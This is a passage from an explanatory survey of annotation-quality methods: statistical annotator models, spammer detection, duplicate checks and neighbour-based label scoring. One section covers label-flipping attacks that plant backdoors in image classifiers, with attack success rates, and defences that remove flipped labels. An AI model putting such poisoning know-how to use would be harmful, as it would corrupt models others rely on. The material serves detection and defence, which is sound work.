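The loop found the flipper because it started from the majority vote. If you swap "car" and "truck" in every true label, and swap the matching entries of every confusion matrix, the model predicts the same answers from the annotators. The data therefore fit one honest annotator and two flippers as well as they fit two honest annotators and one flipper. If most of the annotators on a project flip labels, the model will identify the honest ones as flippers, unless gold items show which labels are correct. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that the loop is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, meaning a solution that small changes can't improve, so it needs a carefully chosen starting point.

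Two annotators are too few to estimate the model, even with unlimited items. With two classes, each item receives one of four combinations of answers. The frequencies of those combinations add up to 1, so only three are independent. The model has five unknowns, namely two error rates for each annotator and one class share. With a third annotator, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

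*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran into this limit when it used the model to combine labels from two language models. It set the starting values from 400 human-labelled items and added priors that favour correct answers. Without this information, many different pairs of confusion matrices would have fitted the labels equally well.

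Two language models may also share mistakes, which violates the assumption that annotators make mistakes independently. If two independent annotators with 80% accuracy agree on a label in a balanced two-class task, the probability that they are right is 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. If the second annotator copies the first, the probability is still 80%. Two sets of answers alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases, so a model that assumes independence overrates annotators who collude or use the same chatbot.

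Ibrahim and colleagues describe simpler versions for datasets with too few labels to estimate full confusion matrices. One, which they call the one-coin model, uses a single accuracy for each annotator, as in the table above. It can't represent an annotator who makes mistakes in only one class, such as a targeted flipper. Other versions add a difficulty for each item, so that an error on a blurred photograph counts less against the annotator, but these have more parameters to estimate.

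### Why a consistently wrong annotator is useful

The annotator with 30% accuracy in the first example was more informative than a coin toss. In a balanced two-class task, the Dawid-Skene model amounts to a weighted vote in which an annotator with accuracy *p* has the weight log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Using natural logarithms, the weight is 1.39 for an accuracy of 80%, 0 for 50% and −0.85 for 30%. A negative weight means that the annotator's answer counts as evidence for the other class.

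Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, built a score for annotators on this idea. Let α be the share of trucks that an annotator calls "truck" and β the share of cars that the annotator calls "car". A spammer is equally likely to say "truck" whatever the photograph shows, so α = 1 − β. An answer from such a person doesn't change the probability of either class. The score is

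*S* = (α + β − 1)²

Raykar and Yu call this the "spammer score", which is a little confusing because a spammer scores 0 and a perfect annotator scores 1. Squaring removes the sign, so someone who flips every label also scores 1. The table gives the scores of the six invented annotators from the first section, who labelled 900 cars and 100 trucks.

| Annotator | Share correct | Kappa with a perfect annotator | Raykar and Yu's score |
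|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, slips on 2% of items | 98% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Thinks pickups are trucks | 94% | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Spammer, clicks at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Spammer, always answers "car" | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Flips every label | 0% | −0.22 | 1 |
| Flips half of the trucks | 95% | 0.64 | 0.25 |

Kappa and the score are both zero for the two spammers, although one of them is right 90% of the time. The score also separates the targeted flipper from the annotator who misread the guidelines, whose accuracy is slightly lower. In practice, though, the team has to estimate α and β from the other annotators' answers, and someone who labels only 20 trucks provides very little evidence about α.

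Raykar and Yu don't count flippers as spammers, because the Dawid-Skene loop can reverse their labels automatically. A team may still prefer to drop those labels, because reversing them helps only while the flipper keeps flipping. An annotator who switches between honest and reversed answers will, on average, look much like one who answers at random.

### How MACE models spamming

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a simpler model that Hovy and colleagues designed to find spammers. It assumes that, on each item, an annotator does the task and gives the correct answer with probability θ, which measures the annotator's competence. Otherwise the annotator spams, drawing a label from a personal probability distribution, ξ, without regard to the item. If an annotator always picks the first option when spamming, ξ puts all the probability on that option. MACE estimates θ, ξ and the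 true answers from the labels alone, using a loop like the one above.

In this model, an honest annotator never makes a mistake. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but the assumption leaves far fewer parameters to estimate than full confusion matrices do.

The assumption also prevents MACE from representing an annotator who flips every label. In MACE, an annotator labels an item of class *k* correctly with probability θ + (1 − θ)ξ*ₖ*, because a spammer is sometimes right by luck. With two classes, the two values of ξ add up to 1, so the two probabilities of a right answer add up to 1 + θ. Subtracting 1 leaves θ, which is the quantity that Raykar and Yu square, and θ can't be negative. MACE can at best treat the flipper as a spammer with zero competence, so it ignores the flipper's labels, whereas Dawid-Skene would reverse them.

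The targeted flipper from the table has α = 0.5 and β = 1, which MACE represents as θ = 0.5 with every spammed answer "car". A lazy annotator who looks at half the photographs and answers "car" for the rest has the same confusion matrix, so no method that compares annotators by their confusion matrices can distinguish the two.

Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied the answers. They calculated the correlation between each measure of reliability and the annotators' actual accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match.

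| Measure of reliability | Does one text follow from another? (164 annotators) | Which event came first? (76) | Which sense of a word? (34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| MACE, basic version | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| MACE, with prior assumptions | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The prior assumptions in the last row favour extreme values of θ because they assume that annotators either try or don't. They make a large difference on the word senses, where nearly everyone was right and one answer dominated. MACE improved the final labels much less than it improved the ranking of annotators. Its labels were 93%, 94% and 99% accurate on the three tasks, compared with 90%, 93% and 99% for majority voting. In simulations with 20 annotators, at least half of them spammers, MACE needed fewer good annotators than majority voting to recover the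 correct labels. Hovy and colleagues found random spammers easier to handle than those who always chose the first option.

### A filter that raises agreement

Many teams use a simpler rule and remove whoever disagrees most with the majority. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) did this when they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label Reddit posts as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. Eight workers labelled each post. After small trial batches, the researchers expected about 80% of labels to match the majority label for the same post, but the first two production batches of 1,000 posts reached only 74.6% and 71.0%. When the researchers investigated, a few prolific workers appeared to be answering at random or by a fixed rule, without reading the posts.

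Rizoiu and colleagues then calculated how often each worker's label matched the majority of the other seven. They flagged anyone below 25%, removed those workers' labels and had the posts labelled again. Agreement in the two batches rose to 0.866 and 0.908.

Part of that rise was inevitable. Hovy and colleagues had warned that removing annotators with low agreement always raises the overall figure, however good their labels are. In the earlier example, two annotators count pickups as trucks and a third labels everything correctly. The first two agree on all 1,000 photographs and each agrees with the third on 940, so the average agreement is 96%. Removing the only correct annotator raises it to 100%.

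The published figures also leave out the most disputed posts, because they cover only posts on which at least five of the eight workers agreed. Across all posts, agreement rose from 0.671 to 0.757 in one batch and from 0.597 to 0.716 in the other. In the same two batches, the share of posts without five matching votes grew from 27.5% to 34.3% and from 56.7% to 67.5%. One possible reason is that the bad workers' labels were removed but not replaced. According to a note to the results, the scores were calculated after removing those labels, and the note doesn't mention replacements. Posts with fewer votes would be less likely to have five matching ones. Their agreement scores would also tend to be higher even if the workers agreed no more than before, since a post with only one vote always has perfect agreement.

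Removing the flagged workers was probably still right, because someone who matches the majority less than 25% of the time on a three-way question is doing worse than chance. But the threshold misses ordinary spammers. A worker who clicks at random among three options matches the majority about a third of the time, so only an unlucky one falls below 25%. A worker who always answers "neither" matches the majority far more often, since 78% of the posts in the final dataset have that label.

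For later batches, Rizoiu and colleagues admitted only workers who had labelled at least 20 posts and matched the majority at least half the time. This stricter rule excludes most random clickers, although about 9% of those who labelled exactly 20 posts would pass by luck. It still admits the worker who always answers "neither". Agreement across all posts in these later batches was 0.740, higher than in either of the first two, even after one of those was cleaned up. This is better evidence than the rescored batches because the posts were new, but selecting workers who think alike would also raise agreement. Comparing the labels with gold items would show whether accuracy had risen too.

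### Tests against known spammers

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) make the main objection to all this filtering in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They argue that on questions without a single right answer, the usual methods often remove people with minority opinions and keep the spammers. They looked for datasets that identified spammers and still included their answers, but only two of the 22 they considered were usable.

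The first, DICES-350, contains 350 items that 123 people rated on a three-point scale for harmful language. Its creators had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. In the second, 207 Mechanical Turk workers used a seven-point scale to answer 16 survey questions about their work, and 40 of them were marked as spammers. In both datasets, every participant answered every question.

Fleisig and colleagues tested MACE's competence score, each annotator's average kappa, and CrowdTruth, a set of quality scores that allows for ambiguous items. CrowdTruth scores each annotator by multiplying two numbers. One measures how similar the annotator's answers are to those of each other annotator, and the other measures how similar they are to the combined answers of everyone else. Clear items and similarity to good annotators get more weight. These weights depend on the quality scores themselves, so the program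 recalculates both until they stabilize.

For each method, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring annotators one at a time and counted how many people the method had classified correctly as spammers or honest annotators. Removing nobody classifies 104 of the 123 raters (85%) and 167 of the 207 survey workers (81%) correctly. Each removal adds one correct classification if the person is a spammer and subtracts one if they are honest, so a method beats removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

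On DICES-350, MACE and kappa managed this while removing fewer than 10% of the raters, and CrowdTruth soon fell below the baseline. On the survey, no method did better than removing no one. The best results came from removing only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters. Four percent of 123 raters is about five people, so even a perfect method would miss most of the 19 spammers at that setting.

Fleisig and colleagues compared the entropy of each person's answers, a measure of how varied they are, and found that most spammers fell within the normal range for honest annotators. The few who stood out had unusually low entropy, because they gave nearly the same answer every time. Random behaviour is therefore the wrong sign to use for detecting spammers, at least in these two datasets.

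Measuring agreement doesn't catch people who always give the same answer. Suppose that on every question 60% of honest people say "no" and 40% say "yes". Two honest people agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Someone who always says "no" agrees with an honest person 60% of the time, and so appears more reliable than the honest people.

Fleisig and colleagues confirmed the pattern by replacing the real spammers' answers with simulated ones. All three methods did well against random clicking. CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets when the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer. Kappa's failure is surprising, since a spammer who always gives the same answer should have a kappa of 0 with any honest annotator. But when two annotators both give the same answer every time, kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, and how a program handles this case may affect the ranking.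 MACE found every constant spammer on DICES-350. On the survey, it found too few to improve on doing nothing, because most questions had the same most common answer. MACE treated that answer as correct and gave the spammers high competence scores.

The researchers also compared the average answer to each question after filtering with the average among only the honest annotators. On the survey, the two stayed close until a method had removed about 5% of the people, and then the gap grew. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth widened the gap fastest and reduced the variety of answers most. A team that removes a tenth of its raters this way could end up with ratings that look more consistent but represent its raters less well.

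This evidence is limited because it comes from only two datasets, both of which ask for opinions, and the spammer marks come from the creators' own checks, which may be wrong about some people. The results don't contradict MACE's high correlations in the earlier tests, since those tests measured accuracy on tasks with expert answers. An annotator who disagrees with the others about whether a photograph shows a truck is more likely to be wrong than one who disagrees about whether a joke is offensive. On questions of opinion, a low agreement score is a better reason to review someone's work than to delete it. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other signals, such as the time spent on each item and test questions with clear answers.

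### Asking annotators for their reasons

A disputed label may be a mistake or a defensible reading of an ambiguous item, and vote counts don't show which. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) separated the two by asking annotators to explain their labels and then to judge the explanations. The task was natural language inference, in which an annotator decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither.

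Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four trained annotators label 500 items that earlier annotators had disagreed about. The annotators could choose more than one label for an item and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, giving 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

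One passage suggests that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. Four annotators judged the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One marked it as following from the passage, one as contradicting it, and two as neither, because the passage gives no upper limit. In the second round, the first two rejected their own reasons, so both of their labels count as errors. But two of the four still accepted the reason for "contradicts", so a vote on the reasons could have kept that label even though the annotator who chose it no longer supported it.

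The 500 items began with 878 labels, counting each different label once per item. When annotators judged their own labels a second time, they removed 129 and left 749, or 1.5 per item, so much of the disagreement was not error by this definition. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only the reasons that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. As with the Reddit posts, the rise to 0.69 is partly automatic, because this rule removes reasons that most of the other annotators did not accept. The rise to 0.50 is harder to dismiss because annotators were judging their own work, although reading everyone else's reasons may have moved them towards the group's view.

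Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested simpler ways to find the 129 errors. When they ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 of the top 100 were errors, compared with about 15 for a random ranking. Rarity is therefore a useful clue, but more than half of those 100 labels were still defended by an annotator who had chosen them. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowd workers on the same items put 35 errors in the top 100. Ranking by the other annotators' judgements of the reasons put 47 there, and using GPT-4, a model from 2023, put 46 there when it could read the reasons.

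The procedure is slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which comes to almost 20 minutes per item across the four of them. Most teams would have time for it only on a sample or on disputed items. It also depends on the annotators' honesty, since someone who made an honest mistake has no reason to defend it, but a saboteur can write a plausible reason and approve it a month later.

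In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used the same data to examine whether disagreement across a task comes mainly from hard items or from people who read the task differently. The odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others. Yet the odds of annotators rejecting their own reasons were about a third lower on ambiguous items, which fits honest differences of interpretation better than carelessness. The first result is partly circular, however, because the researchers used the annotations to identify which items were ambiguous.

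They also modelled the chance that one annotator accepts another's reason, splitting its variation into four parts:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| The person judging, who may be strict or lenient | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pair of author and judge | 0.23 |
| The person who wrote the reason | 0.02 |

If the variation came mainly from the items, the task would behave as though it had one shared truth and some hard cases. If it came mainly from authors and particular pairs, people would be applying different but stable readings. Chew and colleagues conclude that this task is closer to the second case, but their numbers look more mixed. The items vary four times as much as the pairs, the authors hardly differ, and the largest share of the variation comes from some judges being stricter than others. The study included only four people, so none of the estimates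 that concern people can be very precise.

Chew and colleagues add that finding stable groups of annotators who agree with one another wouldn't prove that several answers are valid. Two people may agree because they learned from the same examples or use the same shortcut, or because they are the only two who know the subject.

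## Finding similar inputs with different labels

Comparing annotators requires items that several people have labelled, and many projects pay for few of those. A team can instead compare the labels on duplicates at no extra labelling cost, because the same photograph, document or recording often appears in a dataset more than once. If two copies have different labels and only one label can be right, at least one label is wrong. This check does not require gold items or records of who labelled what. A team can start with identical inputs, then move to nearly identical ones, and then to inputs that merely resemble each other. Each step covers more labels but gives weaker evidence about each one.

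### Exact duplicates

Comparing every pair of documents takes too long, since 400,000 documents form about 80 billion pairs. Instead, a program computes a hash of each file and sorts the hashes. Identical files have identical hashes, so they end up next to each other in the list.

*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (Sourav, Miti and Mony, 2026) reports a search of this kind on a public collection of 5,318 photographs of the back of the eye. The search found 464 groups of identical photographs with more than one diagnosis, containing 942 photographs, or 17.7% of the collection. Unless some patients had two of the listed conditions, each group contains at least one wrong label, so at least 464 labels (8.7%) are wrong. In 332 of the groups, the conflicting labels were among glaucoma, myopia and healthy. The researchers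 could not tell which diagnosis was right, so they removed all 942 photographs.

Hashing the file misses copies that differ only in data the model doesn't receive. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) examined ten datasets that represent computer programs as images, usually by turning the program's bytes directly into pixels. Two Android apps that differ only in their signing certificate have different file hashes but produce the same image. In MalNet-Tiny, one of the ten datasets, no two files had the same hash, yet 16.9% of the images had a pixel-identical copy. It is therefore better to hash both the original file and the model's input, such as the decoded pixels.

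In another of these datasets, MaleX, 17,317 images belong to groups of identical images that include both malware and harmless programs. The labels may still be correct, because two different programs can produce the same image. But a model that sees only the image can't classify both correctly, so the conflict is a problem for training either way.

Conflicts can also arise after labelling. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) combined several collections of babies' cries and found 349 groups of identical recordings with conflicting labels. Some probably come from people labelling the same recording independently. Others come from how someone repackaged a collection or named its folders, or from the rules for translating each collection's labels into a common list. Before blaming an annotator, a team should check whether the label in the dataset is the one the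 annotator gave.

### Near-duplicates

Perceptual hashing gives similar images similar hashes, so it can match a photograph with a compressed copy of itself. An ordinary hash can't do this because some of the pixels differ. A common version of perceptual hashing measures broad patterns of light and dark, then writes a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than average and a 0 for each weaker one. Larson and Leach used 64-bit hashes and counted two images as near-duplicates if their hashes differed in at most four bits. Two random 64-bit strings would differ in about 32.

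They used the labels to check this threshold. If two matched images have different labels, either the match is false or the labeling is inconsistent. On five of the seven datasets they checked this way, at most 0.15% of matched pairs had different labels, compared with 50–99% of random pairs. On the other two, the shares were 18.7% and 10.5%. If loose matching had caused those conflicts, requiring identical hashes should have removed most of them, but 20.1% and 7.7% of the pairs with identical hashes still conflicted, so inconsistent labeling was the more likely cause. In one of the two datasets, all the conflicts came from a single group with 106 images of one malware family and 800 of another. Such a group can produce up to 84,800 conflicting pairs, so counting groups is more informative than counting pairs.

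Perceptual hashing works badly on scanned documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, the audit of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation, looked for two kinds of near-duplicate. One was another scan of the same page, where scanner noise and distortion often change the hash too much for a match. The other was a template match, such as the same purchase order form filled in for two different orders. The filled-in text changes the hash because perceptual hashes are meant to respond to visible differences.

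The labels in this dataset record the type of document, so two pages from the same template should have the same label. If the labels recorded whether an invoice had been paid, two invoices on the same form could correctly have different labels. A team therefore has to decide what counts as a near-duplicate for each labelling task.

The audit replaced hashing with a search in two stages:

1. A neural network called CLIP converts each page into a list of 512 numbers, so that similar pages get similar lists. For each of the 40,000 test pages, the program keeps the ten most similar of the 320,000 training pages. This reduces 12.8 billion possible pairs to 400,000 candidates.
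2. Two other networks examine each candidate pair. SuperPoint finds distinctive points on both pages, and LightGlue matches the points that correspond. The program also compares the text of the pages, using a similarity score that rewards long shared passages. It counts the pair as a duplicate if at least 100 points match and the text similarity is at least 0.2.

To choose these thresholds, the researchers judged a set of candidate pairs by hand. Of the 1,472 pairs they could decide, 403 were true duplicates. The search found about 334 of these (82.9% recall) and made no false matches (100% precision). Both figures may be optimistic, because the researchers measured them on the same pairs they had used to set the thresholds. The recall also leaves out any duplicate that the first stage missed, such as one that CLIP ranked eleventh, because all the pairs had passed that stage.

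The search found a training duplicate for 35.2% of the test pages, ranging from 2% of file folders to 82% of product specifications. The researchers were mainly looking for test pages that were already in the training data, but they also checked whether duplicates and label errors occur together.

| Test pages | Share with a duplicate in the training data |
|---|---|
| Correct label | 36.1% |
| Wrong or doubtful label | 28.1% |
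| – of these, pages that clearly belong in another category | 48.4% |
| – of these, all other pages | 21.4% |

Pages that fit no category, fit several, or remained doubtful seldom have a copy. Pages that clearly belong in a different category have a copy more often than average, but only because most of them come from categories with many duplicates. Within a category, they are about as likely to have a copy as correctly labelled pages.

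About 72% of the test pages with wrong or doubtful labels have no known copy in the training data whose label could be compared with theirs. A copy helps only if its label is different. If annotators regularly file memos as letters, both copies will probably have the same wrong label. Duplicated pages also have better labels than the rest, with 9.4% wrong or doubtful compared with 13.1% for pages without a copy. A team that estimated its error rate only from duplicates would therefore underestimate it.

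### Near-duplicates and label errors in medical images

In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) tested automatic checks on 16,577 photographs of skin conditions with 114 diagnoses. They collected about 496,000 answers from 933 medical crowd workers to identify near-duplicate photographs and clearly wrong diagnoses. Three dermatologists then checked a sample.

The photographs form about 137 million pairs, too many for people to inspect. The researchers instead paired each photograph with its nearest neighbour in a feature space and checked whether the two were near-duplicates. They joined the confirmed pairs into groups, paired each group with its nearest neighbour, and repeated this until they found no more matches. The procedure requires checking at most two pairs per photograph, but it can miss near-duplicates if an unrelated photograph is closer.

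| | Near-duplicates | Label errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of photographs affected | 21% | 32% |
| Agreement among the dermatologists (1 is perfect) | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| AUROC of perceptual hashing | about 0.50 | – |
| AUROC of the best method | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Precision in the best method's top 100 | 100% | 35% or less |

The near-duplicates included small versions of other photographs and pictures of the same skin from another angle. Perceptual hashing did no better than chance, but the test was hard because it included only pairs that a neural network had already scored as similar, without the obviously different pairs that hashing can easily reject. The best method compared features that a network had learned from the photographs without using the diagnoses. Choosing the pairs with a neural network could have favoured this method, but its AUROC hardly changed when Gröger and colleagues added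 pairs chosen in other ways.

Label errors were much harder to find. The best method's top 100 suspects would include at most 35 errors, compared with about 32 in a random 100. The dermatologists also agreed far less on whether a diagnosis was clearly wrong than on whether two photographs were near-duplicates. Different labels on two near-duplicates are therefore a good reason to ask an expert, but the expert may not be able to determine the correct label.

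### Scoring a label by its neighbours

Most inputs have no copy, but nearly all have others that resemble them. To compare these, a program places every input in a feature space and finds its *k* nearest neighbours, the *k* other inputs with the most similar features. The neighbour disagreement of item *i* is the share of those neighbours whose label differs from its own:

*d*(*i*) = (number of the *k* nearest neighbours with another label) / *k*

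Suppose a photograph is labelled "truck", and eight of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "car" and the other two "truck". Its neighbour disagreement is 8/10 = 0.8. If the photograph were labelled "car", the score would be 0.2.

The score works only if most labels in each neighbourhood are right. In a cluster of trucks where 10% have the wrong label "car", a correctly labelled truck disagrees with about 10% of its neighbours, while a mislabelled one disagrees with about 90%. If someone flips 60% of the cluster's labels, the correctly labelled trucks disagree with about 60% of their neighbours and the mislabelled ones with only about 40%, so the check flags the correct labels. This can happen even if nearly all the labels in the rest of the dataset are right.

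Small classes cause a similar problem. If a dataset has only eight photographs of fire engines and *k* is 20, each one has at most seven neighbours of its own class. Its disagreement is then at least 13/20, or 0.65, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the whole class even if every label is correct.

The class-average score compares an input with whole classes instead of individual neighbours. The program averages the features of all the inputs that have a given label, and does this for each label. Writing *f*ᵢ for the features of item *i*, *y*ᵢ for its label and μ*c* for the average of class *c*, the score is

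*p*(*i*) = max over *c* of (*f*ᵢ · μ*c*) − *f*ᵢ · μ*y*ᵢ

The program scales all features and averages to length 1, so the dot product of two of them is larger when they point in more similar directions. The score measures how much better the best-matching class fits than the labeled class.

For example, suppose each image's features are just two numbers. The average car is (1, 0), the average truck is (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph labeled "car" is (0.8, 0.6). The photograph's similarity to the average car is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and its similarity to the average truck is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The score is 0.96 − 0.8 = 0.16, which is evidence that the photograph shows a truck. If the label were "truck", the score would be 0.96 − 0.96 = 0.

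A few wrong labels close together can outvote the correct labels nearby, but they hardly move the average of a large class. However, an average describes a class poorly if the class contains two very different kinds of input. If "truck" covers both pickups and articulated lorries, the average truck may resemble neither, and correctly labelled pickups may be closer to the average car than to the average truck.

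### An early defence against flipped labels

In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) used neighbours to correct flipped labels automatically. For each training example, their program finds the most common label among the *k* nearest neighbours. If the share of neighbours with that label reaches a threshold, the program assigns it to the example. They reasoned that an attacker trying to do as much damage as possible will flip the labels of examples far from the boundary between the classes, where the neighbours clearly contradict the new label.

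The tests of this defence used three two-class tasks, each with 100 training examples: breast tumours, handwritten 1s and 7s, and spam email. An attacker who flipped 20 labels multiplied a linear classifier's error rate by between 2.8 and 6. The defence brought the error rate back to about its level with clean labels on the tumours and email, and to slightly above that level on the digits.

The defence slightly increased the error rate when there was no attack, probably because it relabelled some correct examples where the classes overlap. It also needed trusted data to choose *k*. Paudice and colleagues used 100 examples that the attacker couldn't alter, as many as were in the training set. The reasoning behind the method doesn't cover an attacker who flips examples close to the boundary, where the neighbours already have mixed labels.

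### Why the features should not come from the suspect labels

The feature space determines which examples count as neighbours. The team can conveniently take features from the model it has already trained on the data, but that model has also learned from the wrong labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much this matters.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. An attacker had flipped 1,500 of the labels (3%) without changing any image. The flips were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden weakness that makes a model misclassify images containing a particular pattern, called a trigger. In one version of the attack, a model trained on these labels classified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer. On ordinary test images it was 89.5% accurate, about three percentage points below a model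 trained on clean labels.

Dey and Islam then computed the neighbour disagreement of every training label, with *k* = 20. They changed only the features, not the labels or the test. These are the results for an attack that made the model classify dogs as cats.

| Source of the features | AUROC of neighbour disagreement |
|---|---|
| Model trained on the flipped labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public network trained on other images without labels | 0.967 |
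| Model trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

The third row is only a control, since a real team doesn't have the correct labels, but it shows that this type of model can produce good features. The model in the first row had the same design and learned from the same images. To fit the flipped labels, it had to classify the mislabelled dogs as cats, so their features ended up among those of the cats, and their neighbours' labels matched the wrong label.

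In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect develop during training. They used a version of CIFAR-10 with careless human labels, 39.4% of them wrong in the sample they checked. After two passes through the training data, 45% of images had a label that most of their ten nearest neighbours contradicted. After 40 passes, only 9% did, although the labels were as wrong as before. The neighbour test also failed on text, where its AUROC on the finished model's features averaged 0.53 across nine combinations of language model and dataset.

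*SEI-SHIELD* (2026) applies the same lesson to recognising radio transmitters by their signals. It first learns features from the signals without using the labels, then checks whether each signal's neighbours share its label.

### What happened after retraining

Dey and Islam also removed the most suspicious images and retrained the model to see whether the backdoor was gone. They did this for four pairs of classes, using DINOv2 features and a version of the class-average score. This version drops the 20% of images in each class that are furthest from the class average, then recalculates the average so that flipped images distort it less.

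| Attack | Attack success with no check | Attack success after removal | Images likely to pass as the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks taken for deer | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Cars taken for trucks | 99.4% | 24.6% | 72 |
| Cats taken for dogs | 94.4% | 24.4% | 82 |
| Dogs taken for cats | 94.7% | 24.3% | 265 |

The check removed the first attack completely. It discarded 2,981 images, or 6% of the training set, but accuracy on ordinary images rose to 92.2%, close to the 92.6% of a model trained on clean labels. About a quarter of the attack remained on the other three pairs. Some of that is ordinary error, since even a model trained on clean labels misclassified 6% of the dogs with the trigger as cats.

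The last column may explain the difference. It counts the images of the first class that have at least half of their 20 nearest neighbours in the second. No truck had that many deer neighbours, but 265 dogs had that many cat neighbours. If someone relabelled one of those dogs as a cat, the new label would match at least half of its neighbours, so a check against them would not flag it. A team can make this count before training, provided that most of its labels are right. However, the outcome was about the same for 72 images as for 265, and only one pair of classes showed complete success. At best, the count shows whether a pair is vulnerable, not how vulnerable it is.

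Dey and Islam compared their results with SPECTRE, an existing defence that looks for unusual images in the features of the model trained on the flipped labels. SPECTRE also nearly eliminated the attack on trucks, leaving 1%, but it deleted 10,000 images to do so. Deleting the same number left 51% of the attack on dogs.

A higher detection score did not always lead to a safer model. In another comparison on the dog attack, each method removed 2,728 images.

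| Method, using DINOv2 features | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour similarity, a finer-grained version | 0.971 | 56.9% |
| Confident learning, based on predicted probabilities | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Class average | 0.951 | 23.0% |
| Class average without the furthest fifth | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The two class-average methods have the lowest AUROC, but removing the images they rank highest leaves the least of the attack. This is possible because AUROC counts every correct label equally, while removal affects only the top of the list. Suppose that 2,400 of the 48,500 correct labels rank above all 1,500 flipped ones, and the rest rank below them. The AUROC is then 1 − 2,400/48,500, or 0.95, which is high, but deleting the top 2,400 images would remove no flipped labels.

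Dey and Islam also point to the small reversals in this table, such as the one between the last two rows. These reversals are weak evidence because the attack success of the trimmed class-average method varied by about 2.5 points between training runs. The gap between confident learning and the class-average methods is far too large to be explained by that variation.

The study covers one dataset, and DINOv2 was already good at recognising this kind of picture. It classifies CIFAR-10 with 96.3% accuracy using only its features and the labels of similar images. Dey and Islam warn that useful neighbourhoods may not form in fields such as medical or satellite imaging. The results on the skin photographs support that concern. The best method there also compared distances within and between classes, using features learned without labels, but reached an AUROC of only 0.58. Running time is less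 of an obstacle. Computing the DINOv2 features took about 8% as long as training the model once, and a team can reuse them for every later check.

### When both labels may be reasonable

Similar inputs can also have different labels because the guidelines are unclear or the inputs are boundary cases. The pattern of the conflicts helps distinguish these cases from errors by one annotator.

| Pattern of the conflicts | Likely explanation |
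|---|---|
| The same two labels keep clashing, with many annotators on each side | The guidelines don't separate the two classes clearly |
| Older labels clash with newer ones | The instructions changed |
| One annotator is in the minority in most of the conflicts | That annotator misread the task, spammed or flipped labels |
| Many annotators change their own answer when they see the item again | The item is a boundary case |
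| The annotators' original answers agree, but the stored labels don't | Someone made a mistake when merging or converting the data |

When labeling instructions don't cover a case, annotators can give conflicting labels that look like errors. *Theia* (2026) describes crowd workers who gave opposite answers when asked whether something was on fire in nearly identical pictures of small, contained fires, such as campfires. Stating in the instructions whether a campfire counts would probably have prevented this. Similarly, many of the conflicts in the malware images arose because categories such as adware and spyware overlap.

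The scanned documents had no published category definitions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* corrected 3,878 pages labeled "letter", and 84% of them were memos. Press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation", which the auditors noticed only after reading many pages of each. Errors that mostly go in one direction can also come from targeted flipping, so the team needs to know who assigned the labels. If the errors are spread across most of the annotators, a missing rule is a much more likely cause than sabotage.

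*The Confusion is Real* (2026) showed people some of the same images twice, and 17% of the repeated images got a different label from the same person the second time. When participants looked for slips in their own answers, they found at most two in 100 images. Slips at that rate would change only about 4% of the repeated answers, so most of the changes probably came from uncertainty about the image. For example, 71% of participants changed their answer when they saw a poor-quality picture of a young boy again. The possible labels included "baby", "boy" and "girl", and part of the difficulty was that nobody had defined the age at which a baby becomes a boy or a girl. Better guidelines could fix that, but they can't help people tell a boy from a girl if the picture doesn't show enough detail.

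One test is to write the missing rule and have annotators relabel a sample of the disputed items without seeing the old labels. If they now agree, the guidelines were the problem. If they still disagree, the items are probably boundary cases, and forcing a single label would hide real uncertainty.

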